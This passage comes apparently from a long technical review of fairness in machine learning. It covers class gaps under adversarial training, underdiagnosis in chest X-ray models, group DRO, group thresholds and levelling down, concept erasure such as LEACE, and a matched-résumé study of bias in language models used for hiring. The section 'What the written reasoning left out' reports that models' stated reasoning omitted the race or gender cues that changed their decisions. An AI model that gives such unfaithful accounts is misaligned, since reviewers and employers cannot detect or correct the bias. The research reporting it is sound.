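where $R$ is the ratio of class sizes, $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve below a given point, and $a$ is the distance from the class's average to the midpoint between the classes, in standard deviations of the classifier's score. The value of $s$ is the distance that the classifier can count on. For the ordinary classifier, both $a$ and $s$ are 4. For the robust classifier, $a$ is 2, but $s$ is only 0.5 because the attacker can remove most of the separation.

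With $\ln R = 2$, the rarer class's error rate rises from 0.009% to 50%, while the common class's stays below 0.01%. When an attacker can make the measurements nearly useless, guessing the more common class becomes a good strategy, and the robust classifier favours that class even on unattacked inputs. This result isn't universal, because Hu, Wu and colleagues also find that class size has a different effect when the data contain more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

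### Equal errors can reduce robustness

The last row of the threshold table illustrates the conflict that Tran and colleagues describe. Equalising the errors moves the threshold into the dense part of the compact class, so more images lie close to it. Boundary errors rise from 5.1% to 6.4%, and normal errors also increase. In their model, the equal-error threshold is closer to the images, on average, than any other threshold between the two class averages.

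They then tested deep networks on UTKFace and other datasets, adding a penalty to the loss when a group's loss differed from the average. A stronger penalty reduced the gaps in normal accuracy but increased normal errors. In one network that predicted people's ethnicity, the penalty increased boundary errors by up to 9%. When they combined the penalty with adversarial training, a stronger penalty still moved images closer to the boundary, and a larger training budget still increased normal errors.

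This is reasonable evidence of a conflict in those networks, but some of the measurements are indirect. Tran and colleagues estimated distance to the decision boundary from the gap between the network's two highest probabilities, which can shrink when the network becomes less confident, even if the boundary hasn't moved. Their main experiments also used a one-step attack with a random start, which can miss adversarial examples that PGD would find.

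A larger limitation is that in both their theory and the ethnicity task, the group was also the label being predicted. In most demographic audits, each group contains both positive and negative cases, and the conflict need not arise. In the rash clinic described earlier, lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 closes the gap in missed rashes between light and dark skin. An attacker who could change measured redness by 0.25 could reverse about 48 of the 975 correct diagnoses at a threshold of 5, and about 30 of the 820 at a threshold of 3. The lower threshold therefore causes many more errors when there is no attack, but a smaller share of its correct diagnoses can be reversed by one.

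Robustness bias, meaning unequal robustness between groups, is distinct from both average robustness and unequal accuracy. Tran and colleagues found that equalising accuracy could lower average robustness, but a network could become less robust on average while the difference between groups shrinks. Nanda and colleagues, who study that difference, point out that two classifiers can both have perfect accuracy for every group and still differ in robustness bias, so reducing robustness bias does not necessarily make error rates less equal.

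Tran and colleagues propose limiting how much any one mistake can add to the loss. With labels of +1 and −1 and a score $f(x)$, they use

$$\text{loss} = \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1 - y\,f(x))\big)$$

Under the usual loss, a confidently wrong score of −10 for a positive case counts about eight times as much as a score of −1. Under the alternative loss, both count as 1, so a few extreme cases in one group can't pull the boundary as far towards the other group. In the paper's experiments, the alternative loss led to fewer errors under attack than the usual loss, though the conflict remained.

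### Reweighting classes and changing their budgets

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to help the classes that adversarial training protects least. Starting from an adversarially trained network, they repeatedly measured each class's normal errors and boundary errors on held-out images. "Reweighting" gives a class more influence on the loss if its errors exceed the average by more than a set amount. "Remargining" trains such a class against a larger perturbation budget, up to 16/255, while the test budget stays at 8/255.

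| Training on CIFAR-10 | Normal error, average | Normal error, worst class | Error under attack, average | Error under attack, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| With reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| With larger budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| With both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Using both methods reduced the worst class's error under attack by 13.2 points. The averages imply that the other nine classes' mean error also fell by about 2.6 points under attack, but rose by about 2.4 points on normal images. Xu and colleagues don't report the best class separately, so it could have lost more accuracy than these averages suggest.

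On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the combination lowered every average error rate, as well as error on the worst class. Average normal error fell from 9.4% to 7.7%, and normal error on the worst digit fell from 19.8% to 12.8%. Some of the improvement may come from extra training, since the method continues training a model that has already been adversarially trained.

When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to boundary errors on deer, the network made fewer of them but more normal errors on the same class. Training with a larger perturbation budget for deer reduced boundary errors without increasing normal errors.

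Later methods mostly refine these ideas. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes several, including DAFA, which sets weights and budgets so that a weak class can gain robustness while a similar, stronger class loses some. In CIFAR-10, this could make a model more robust on cats but less robust on dogs. Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) focuses on whichever classes are performing worst. The paper's own method instead changes the labels to train the model to be more certain about some classes than others.

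*FERD* (2025) applies the same aim to distillation, in which a smaller network learns from a robust one, when the original training data are unavailable. It still describes large differences between classes as an inevitable result of making a network more robust overall. *GF-Score* measures these differences without attacks or retraining, which could reduce the computation needed to monitor them.

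All these methods target classes, and applying them to demographic groups would require group labels for the training data. Nanda and colleagues tested a remedy for racial differences in UTKFace. They measured the share of correctly classified people in each group who were beyond a given distance from the decision boundary, and added a penalty for differences in that share. The groups' distances became more similar. But training can also reduce such a penalty by moving the safer group closer to the boundary. If two groups' robust accuracy went from 60% and 40% to 41% and 40%, the gap would almost disappear, but neither group would be better protected. Minimising the worst group's loss does not reward harming the better-off group, though that group may still lose accuracy.

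## Reducing demographic gaps through data, training and thresholds

Developers can often narrow an error gap between demographic groups by changing the training data, the loss, the network's last layer or the decision threshold, even without knowing which features the network uses. Each change works only for some causes of a gap, so a developer first has to find out why the gap exists. That can be hard, as in chest X-ray diagnosis, where researchers disagree about what causes the gaps.

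### Underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 images, both separately and combined. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease whom a network labels "no finding". In one collection, MIMIC-CXR, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in more than one of these groups often had even higher rates. The pattern was different in the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though few patients there were over 80.

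The groups with more underdiagnosis had lower rates of false positives, where a network reports disease in a healthy patient. Random noise would have raised both error rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the networks were systematically calling these patients healthy. They suspected that this bias came from the data. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and doctors already miss some diseases more often in Black patients. A network trained on such records could repeat the doctors' mistakes and add its own.

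Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the same pattern could arise if groups differ in age or other characteristics, disease rate or label accuracy. In CheXpert, for example, 7% of white women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of Black women under 40. Suppose an X-ray shows signs that are five times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one. A network that can recognise age and race, and correctly combines this evidence with each group's disease rate, would give a 27% chance of "no finding" for the older white woman and 57% for the younger Black woman. With a threshold of 50%, it would call only the younger woman healthy. More sick patients in her group would therefore go undiagnosed, even if every label were correct.

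The test data make the causes hard to separate. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random, so any labelling errors in the training images also appeared in the test images. A network that had learned the doctors' mistakes could therefore look fairer than an accurate one. When radiologists checked part of CheXpert, the software's "no finding" labels also proved noisy, with an F1 score of only 0.76, where 1 is perfect. Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, also objected that the study had not dealt with other differences between the groups.

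Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the networks were fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, because a missed patient loses treatment whatever causes the gap. The appropriate remedy still depends on the cause.

Later evidence suggests that no single explanation is enough. In Glocker and colleagues' balanced test sets, some racial gaps disappeared but others remained. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on X-rays and their reports, without separate diagnostic labels. On 666 CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled, the model had larger gaps by sex, age and race than three radiologists did. Faulty labelling software can't explain that result, although the reports used in training could still contain doctors' mistakes.

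### Changing the data

Collecting more images from a group helps if the network was trained on too few to learn what a disease looks like in that group. Developers who can't get more images can reweight the ones they have so that smaller groups count for more in the loss. In MIMIC-CXR, white patients account for 67.6% of the images with a recorded race and Black patients for 18.6%, so giving the two groups equal influence would require weighting each Black patient's image 3.6 times as heavily as a white patient's. But reweighting adds no new information, and a network can simply memorise a small group's images.

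Neither collecting more data nor reweighting it corrects wrong labels. If doctors miss disease in one group, collecting more of their records adds more mistakes, and reweighting gives the existing mistakes more influence. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy.

How much wrong labels matter depends on whether the network can recognise the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, write the probability of disease $y$ given an image $x$ as an average over the groups $a$:

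$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\,p(a \mid x)$$

Suppose patients with a certain kind of X-ray have an 80% chance of disease, but doctors have recorded a quarter of the sick patients in group B as healthy. Then 60% of group B patients with this kind of X-ray are labelled as sick. If B makes up 20% of these patients and the network can't recognise the group, it learns to predict 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 76% for everyone. If it can recognise the group, it learns to predict 60% for B. With a threshold of 70%, only the network that recognises group B misses the disease in that group.

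Jones and Glocker report an experiment in which 25% of the sick patients in one group were deliberately mislabelled as healthy. They used eleven combinations of a medical dataset and an attribute such as sex or age. Accuracy did not fall significantly where a classifier's AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy the easier it was to recognise. All six chest X-ray combinations had AUCs above 0.9, so chest X-ray networks are especially vulnerable to labelling errors in one group.

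Synthetic images are another way to add data. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) reports that pretraining on synthetic X-rays reduced the underdiagnosis gap between the best- and worst-served sex-and-age groups. The gap fell from 34.9 to 26.9 percentage points on the NIH collection and from 60.3 to 49.0 on PadChest, a Spanish collection. These reductions are useful, but the gap on PadChest is still very large.

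### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of inputs and labels in group $g$. Suppose group A makes up 90% of the data and has a loss of 0.2, while group B makes up the rest and has a loss of 0.8. A change in the weights that raised A's loss to 0.25 and lowered B's to 0.5 would be worse under ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss, because that average would rise from 0.26 to 0.275. The same change would be better under group DRO, which minimizes the highest group loss, because that loss would fall from 0.8 to 0.5. Group DRO needs group labels during training but not when the network is used.

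In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that this often fails in large networks. One task was to recognise blond hair in 162,770 celebrity photographs, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. They defined four groups by hair colour and gender.

| Training setting | Average accuracy, ordinary | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
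|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the network memorised nearly every training photograph, including those of the smallest group. Every group's training loss was therefore close to zero, so group DRO had nothing to correct. The errors appeared only on new photographs.

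A strong penalty on large weights, or stopping training early, prevents the network from memorising all its training data, so some training errors remain. The objective then determines which group has most of them. With the strong penalty, training accuracy on the worst group was 40.4% under ordinary training and 93.4% under group DRO. Because accuracy on small groups still tends to be lower on new data than in training, Sagawa and colleagues also propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a number the developer chooses.

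Group DRO suits a gap that arises because training reduces average loss while leaving a small group's loss high. It is a poor choice when that group's labels are wrong, because wrong labels raise the group's loss and training then concentrates on fitting them.

Results on chest X-rays are mixed. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, studied rare findings, which networks miss most often. Group DRO reduced the average share of missed cases from 66.5% to 54.0% on VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, but increased it from 85.9% to 88.8% on MIMIC-CXR.

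### Retraining only the last layer

A network may have learned to recognise the disease but give too much weight to a shortcut when it combines its features into a score. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes a repair for this case that takes little compute. Developers train a new last layer on a small, group-balanced set of images and keep the other layers fixed.

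Suppose a hospital's side marker appears on most X-rays of sick patients in the original data. If the marker is equally common among sick and healthy patients in the balanced set, it no longer predicts the label there, and the new layer is unlikely to rely on it. For a network with 1,024 activations in its last hidden layer, the developer has to fit only 1,024 weights and one bias for each disease.

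Retraining only the last layer can't help if the earlier layers never learned what the disease looks like in one group. Balancing the images for one shortcut may also leave others in place. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy for the worst-performing group, but that the networks remained susceptible to shortcuts.

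### Separate thresholds for each group

Developers can also adjust the decision threshold without retraining the network. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show how to choose a threshold for each group so that all groups have equal true positive rates, which they call equal opportunity. Their stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates.

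Suppose a network gives each X-ray a disease score, and patients who score above 50 get an urgent review. Within each group, the scores of healthy and sick patients each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The table compares group A with two possible versions of group B. In the first, every score is 5 points too low. In the second, poorer images make sick patients harder to distinguish from healthy ones.

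| | Group A | Group B, low scores | Group B, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, healthy patients | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| Average score, sick patients | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| Missed at a threshold of 50 | 16% | 31% | 31% |
| False alarms at a threshold of 50 | 16% | 7% | 16% |
| Missed at a threshold of 45 | – | 16% | 16% |
| False alarms at a threshold of 45 | – | 16% | 31% |

An auditor who measured only missed cases could not distinguish the two versions of group B. A threshold of 45 solves the problem completely if the scores are too low. If the images are poor, the same threshold reduces missed cases but adds false alarms, and improving the images would be a better remedy.

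Real gaps sometimes resemble those that arise when a model gives one group lower scores. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* describes a network that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. The network detected 32 percentage points fewer of the cases among Asian patients than among white patients, but correctly identified 14 points more of those without the condition. A lower threshold for Asian patients would probably narrow both gaps.

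Separate thresholds have practical drawbacks. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that small groups provide too little data to set a threshold accurately, and that each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds. Their categories for sex, age, race and insurance would require 180 thresholds. The hospital would also have to know every patient's group, and people don't always report their race consistently.

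The legal objection to separate thresholds is that they treat people differently because of their group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. That ban does not cover diagnosis, but separate thresholds would still treat two patients with the same score differently because of their race. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits race and sex discrimination in federally funded health programmes, but its text does not specify whether using separate thresholds to correct an error gap would count as discrimination.

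One argument for separate thresholds is that equal scores do not always mean equal risk. In the version with low scores, if half the patients in each group are sick, a score of 50 means a 50% chance of disease in group A and 73% in group B. A single threshold then treats patients with the same risk differently.

Pham and colleagues tested a method that does not use a patient's group at the time of decision. They set one threshold per disease for everyone, choosing it to detect as many cases as possible in the worst-served group while keeping at least 5% of alerts correct on the data used to set it. For five rare findings in VinDr-CXR, the average share of missed cases fell from 47.1% to 26.9%, without any change to the network. However, alerts rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 X-rays. There were only 56 such findings in 1,500 X-rays, so at least 35 of those 39 alerts were false. Requiring 10%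 of alerts to be correct lowered the rate to 18.2 alerts per 100 X-rays, with 31.3% of cases missed, which may be a better compromise for a busy department.

The share of cases missed for the worse-served sex appeared to fall even more, from 50.7% to 15.7%, but only 49% of the images had usable records of sex. On the much larger MIMIC-CXR test set, the same rule reduced the share of rare findings missed from 86.6% to 74.1%, so most patients with these conditions would still have gone undetected.

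### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

No choice of thresholds can satisfy equalized odds in the version with poor images without harming group A. At a threshold of 50, both groups have the same false alarm rate, but the network misses 16% of the sick patients in A and 31% in B. To make the miss rates equal too, the hospital could ignore the score for 22% of the patients in A and send 16% of those patients for urgent review at random. It would then miss 31% of the sick patients in both groups, without benefiting anyone in B.

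Closing a gap in this way is called levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, identified the problem in image classifiers trained to be fair. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain that most fairness measures require equal rates without specifying how good those rates should be. When a developer enforces equality and then maximises accuracy, the best remaining solution often makes one group worse off. They add that this doesn't always happen, for instance when a model isn't flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

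The usual response is to add a constraint. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* compares models by the smallest gap they achieve while keeping overall AUC above a fixed level, such as 0.8. This rules out models that achieve equality by performing poorly for every group, but one group's results can still get worse while overall AUC stays above that level. A stricter rule would require the model to perform at least as well for every group as it did before the change. In the example, that rule would forbid the random reviews, and the hospital would have to improve the images or accept some gap.

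A smaller gap is therefore not always better. *Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* reports that RayDINO, a foundation model for X-rays, was more sensitive than two rival models to whether training and test patients were of the same sex. But when researchers trained it on women and tested it on men in the NIH collection, its AUC was 0.853, compared with 0.842 for ARK6, one of the rivals. Choosing ARK6 for its smaller gap would have given those men less accurate diagnoses.

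### When the network moves to another hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* also tests whether such fixes last. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, using ordinary training and several methods meant to reduce gaps. At the original hospital, ordinary training produced a 20-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults in how often an enlarged heart was missed. Group DRO and DANN both closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy. DANN trains the network so that a second network can't identify a patient's group from its activations. The fairer networks did worse on some other measures, including how well their probabilities matched actual disease rates in each group.

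Many of these improvements did not carry over to other hospitals. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute. In five, networks with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, gaps at the original hospital were only weakly related to gaps elsewhere. Another network, trained on CheXpert, had almost no underdiagnosis gap between men and women on that dataset. On MIMIC-CXR, its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of about 3 points.

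When the researchers had only the original hospital's data to choose a network, picking the one whose activations revealed least about demographic groups led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than picking the one with the smallest gap at the original. DANN also had the smallest average gap at new hospitals. One plausible reason is that the relationship between race and disease varies between hospitals, so a network that relies on it will make different errors at a new one. The p-values for these comparisons, as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, exaggerate the strength of the evidence because they depend on how many times the researchers resampled the same results.

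A mathematical result in the primer by Jones and Glocker is consistent with this finding. If the test data come from the same source as the training data, removing group information that ordinary training would have used must discard something useful for prediction. Removing that information can improve accuracy only where the association with the group is different or absent. This may be why these methods often look disappointing in tests at a single hospital.

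Results on newer foundation models give less reason to judge a model by how much demographic information it encodes. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) adapted the foundation model Rad-DINO in three ways to diagnose eight conditions. The most powerful method raised the AUC for pneumonia from 0.791 to 0.855 but did not consistently narrow the gaps between groups. Versions that used only the model's early layers contained the least information about race, yet had some of the largest gaps. These results show that a developer can't infer a gap from how much demographic information a model encodes. They don't contradict the finding about new hospitals, because Gupta and colleagues tested only MIMIC-CXR.

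Foundation models also need to be tested on more than a few common diseases. On PadChest, the model that researchers had compared with three radiologists showed gaps of more than 20 points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 of 48 findings. The gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of the 48.

### Choosing the remedy and testing again

A developer who guesses at the cause of a demographic gap can make the problem worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients in group B are sick, but doctors have recorded 50 of them as healthy. A perfect network would flag all 200. An audit based on the records would count 50 of those flags as false alarms, a rate of 5.9%, compared with zero in a correctly labelled group A. The hospital might then raise group B's threshold to remove the apparent gap, and so miss patients who are sick. A network that had copied the doctors' mistakes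 would flag only 150 patients and pass the same audit, even though it missed a quarter of the sick patients in group B.

To avoid this, the developer could ask several radiologists to reread a sample from each group without seeing the original labels, and compare their readings with later scans or test results where possible. If the labels appear accurate, the developer can then compare patients of the same age with the same disease across groups. If a gap remains, the developer should check whether one group's scores are uniformly too low or whether the network is worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones in that group.

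| Change | Cause it addresses | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| More or reweighted data | Too few examples of a group | Each group's errors on new patients, including the largest group's |
| New labels | Doctors or software mislabelled one group more often | The old and new networks on a relabelled test set |
| Group DRO | Training sacrificed a small group | Training and test accuracy for the smallest group; groups left out of the objective |
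| New last layer | The network gives too much weight to a known shortcut | Images in which the shortcut is missing or points to the wrong answer |
| New thresholds | One group's scores are too high or too low | Both error rates and the number of alerts, again whenever disease rates change |

The network also needs a new robustness test after every change, because equalising errors between groups can move patients closer to the decision boundary. The receiving hospital should repeat the group comparison on its own patients before it uses the network. This may be the first time the comparison is made on external data, because as of 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to test diagnostic networks on such data.

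## Editing demographic information out of a model's activations

A developer who finds that a model's decisions depend on race or sex can try to remove that information from the activations while the model runs. Researchers call this concept erasure. The same edit applies to everyone, so the developer doesn't need to know each person's group when the model is in use. However, the developer needs labelled examples to find what to remove, and white-box access to make the edit.

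### From word embeddings to LEACE

The method began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction from the differences between pairs such as "she" and "he". If $u$ is that direction, with length 1, this formula removes the gender component from the embedding $w$ of a word that ought to be neutral:

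$$w' = w - (w \cdot u)\,u$$

After the edit, "nurse" is about as close to "he" as to "she". But it may still be close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", and those distances reveal which words had female associations. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two such methods and found that they mostly hid the bias. The distances between the supposedly neutral words still reflected gender, so anyone with the edited embeddings could recover it.

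Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activations. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score at the group's average activations. If those averages are the same, the probe gives every group the same average score, and variation around that average can only add to the loss.

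LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the attribute, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, LEACE removes a single direction. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a direction by simple projection is a special case of LEACE in which the activations already have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations.

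The guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose men's activations on two units are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, and women's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability. Both groups average (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way gives everyone the same probability of being a man. But the product of the two activations is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman, so a nonlinear probe that multiplies them can tell the groups apart.

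Real activations behave similarly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from celebrity photographs. On new photographs, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an average AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can block every non-linear method without damaging the activations, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose.

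They also tested whether LEACE makes decisions fairer, using short biographies and BERT, an early language model. A classifier predicted each person's profession from BERT's last layer. Before the edit, its true positive rates for men and women differed by 0.198 on average across professions. The edit reduced the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158. LEACE equalises the average activations for men and women over all the biographies, but the averages can still differ within a profession such as nursing, and a new classifier can pick up those differences. A developer who erases gender and then continues training could lose most of the benefit.

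### A matched-pair test on résumés

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this kind of edit to hiring. To measure the bias first, they made matched versions of 111 real résumés from people in information technology, varying only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of principles.

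Matching makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a model decides differently between the two candidates in 20 of 222 pairs, and favours the Black candidate in 17 of those 20. The interview rates then differ by 14/222, or 6.3 percentage points. If race had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. With two unrelated sets of 222 résumés and an interview rate of about half, the same gap would be 1.3 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

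With simple prompts, the instructions appeared to work. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text from its careers page. The table shows the results for four open models when the prompts included details about Meta, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers indicate bias in favour of Black candidates.

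| Model | Race gap, simple prompt | Race gap, company details | Race gap, company details and edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 points | 2.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 points | 10.3 points | 0.2 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 points | 3.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 points | 11.6 points | −0.6 points |

Women also got more interviews than men once the prompts included company details, though the gaps were usually smaller (6.8 points for Mistral).

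Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when given the same company details. The gaps mostly shrank when the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding. They grew again when the prompt also limited acceptances to roughly the top 10% of candidates. Gemini's average race gap, for example, went from almost zero to about 7 points. An employer who tested only one version of the prompt could easily have missed the problem.

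It is unclear why the bias favours Black and female candidates. Meta's careers page includes language about diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted that language. Details about General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction. Other models and tasks have shown the opposite bias, so these results don't establish which groups hiring models favour in general.

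### What the written reasoning left out

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for keywords about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. In the settings with significant bias, they found no reasoning that mentioned either as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of the explanations mentioned this.

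In one example, the model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. Its explanations for both decisions mentioned about 20 years of experience, a government and military background, and a poorly presented résumé. The explanation for accepting Williams was that the experience outweighed the weaknesses, while the explanation for rejecting Baker was that it did not. Either explanation would look reasonable to a reviewer who saw only one of them.

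### How the edit works

Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions in a separate set of artificial decision scenarios, not in the résumés. For each attribute and each layer, they did the following:

1. Average the activations for each group, giving $r_+$ and $r_-$.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by that unit's standard deviation $\sigma$, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the direction $u$.
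3. Find the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model runs, move every activation $v$ along $u$ until it reaches the midpoint.

The last two steps are

$$b = \tfrac12\,(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u), \qquad v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose a layer has two units, with standard deviations of 10 and 5. The average activations are (8, 6) for one group and (2, 2) for the other. The difference is (6, 4), and dividing by the standard deviations gives (0.6, 0.8), which already has length 1. Along this direction the groups average 9.6 and 2.8, so the midpoint is 6.2.

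An applicant with activations (9, 5) has a value of 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 9.4 along $u$, which is 3.2 above the target of 6.2. The edit subtracts 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (7.08, 2.44). An applicant with activations (1, 3) has a value of 3.0, so the edit adds the same vector and gives (2.92, 5.56). Both applicants now have the same value along $u$, but they still differ in the perpendicular direction, which could carry information about their qualifications.

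The midpoint between the two groups' averages matters because later layers were trained on values in the usual range. Setting both applicants' values to zero would put them outside the range between those averages. In early trials, zeroing the directions worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

This edit doesn't have LEACE's guarantee. In the example, the group averages after the edit are (5.96, 3.28) and (4.04, 4.72), so a linear probe could still tell the groups apart. This is because the scaling in step 2 turned $u$ slightly away from the true difference between the groups, and the edit removes only the part of that difference along $u$. The argument for the method therefore depends on the decisions it produces.

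### What the edit achieved and what it cost

Averaged over the four instructions, the remaining race and gender gaps were below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1 point. These averages somewhat understate the gaps, because a gap in favour of white candidates under one instruction cancels a gap in favour of Black candidates under another. Under single instructions, gaps reached 4.5 points for race and 5.4 for gender, both in Gemma-3 12B. Most of these gaps are still much smaller than the same model's gaps without the edit.

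In another test, Karvonen and Marks removed names and pronouns from the résumés and added a line about an alumni network to each. The network was at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Gemma-3 12B and Mistral each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. After the edit, Gemma favoured the other candidates by about 2 points and Mistral by about 1. College names also signal prestige and region, but the researchers had found the race direction without using colleges, so the edit's success suggests that race caused at least part of the gap.

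On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the losses varied by model:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

The edit had a larger side effect on hiring decisions, which MMLU doesn't test. With the Meta details, Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, while Mistral's fell from 39.7% to 32.9%. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain the Gemma result. Under the shortest instruction, Gemma originally selected 43% of white candidates and 56% of Black candidates for interviews. After the edit, the rates were 72% and 73%, nearly equal but well above either original rate.

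The study was also limited to information technology jobs, two racial groups and two genders, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. The researchers could measure bias in the closed models but couldn't apply the edit, because outsiders can't alter those models' activations. An employer who uses a closed model can run the same matched pairs but would have to ask the developer to fix any bias.

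### When an edit doesn't transfer

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, got less encouraging results with two smaller models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They invented university and job applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or white. Gemma favoured white and Asian applicants. Telling it not to discriminate increased its bias score by 45% in admissions and more than doubled it in hiring.

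They used a form of activation patching to find the part of the activations that carried race. To test each candidate, they measured how often swapping it between applicants had the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. For Gemma, the highest rate was 85% in admissions and 84% in hiring, using 500 of the 2,048 dimensions. They then replaced each applicant's values in those dimensions with an average across races, which reduced the bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring.

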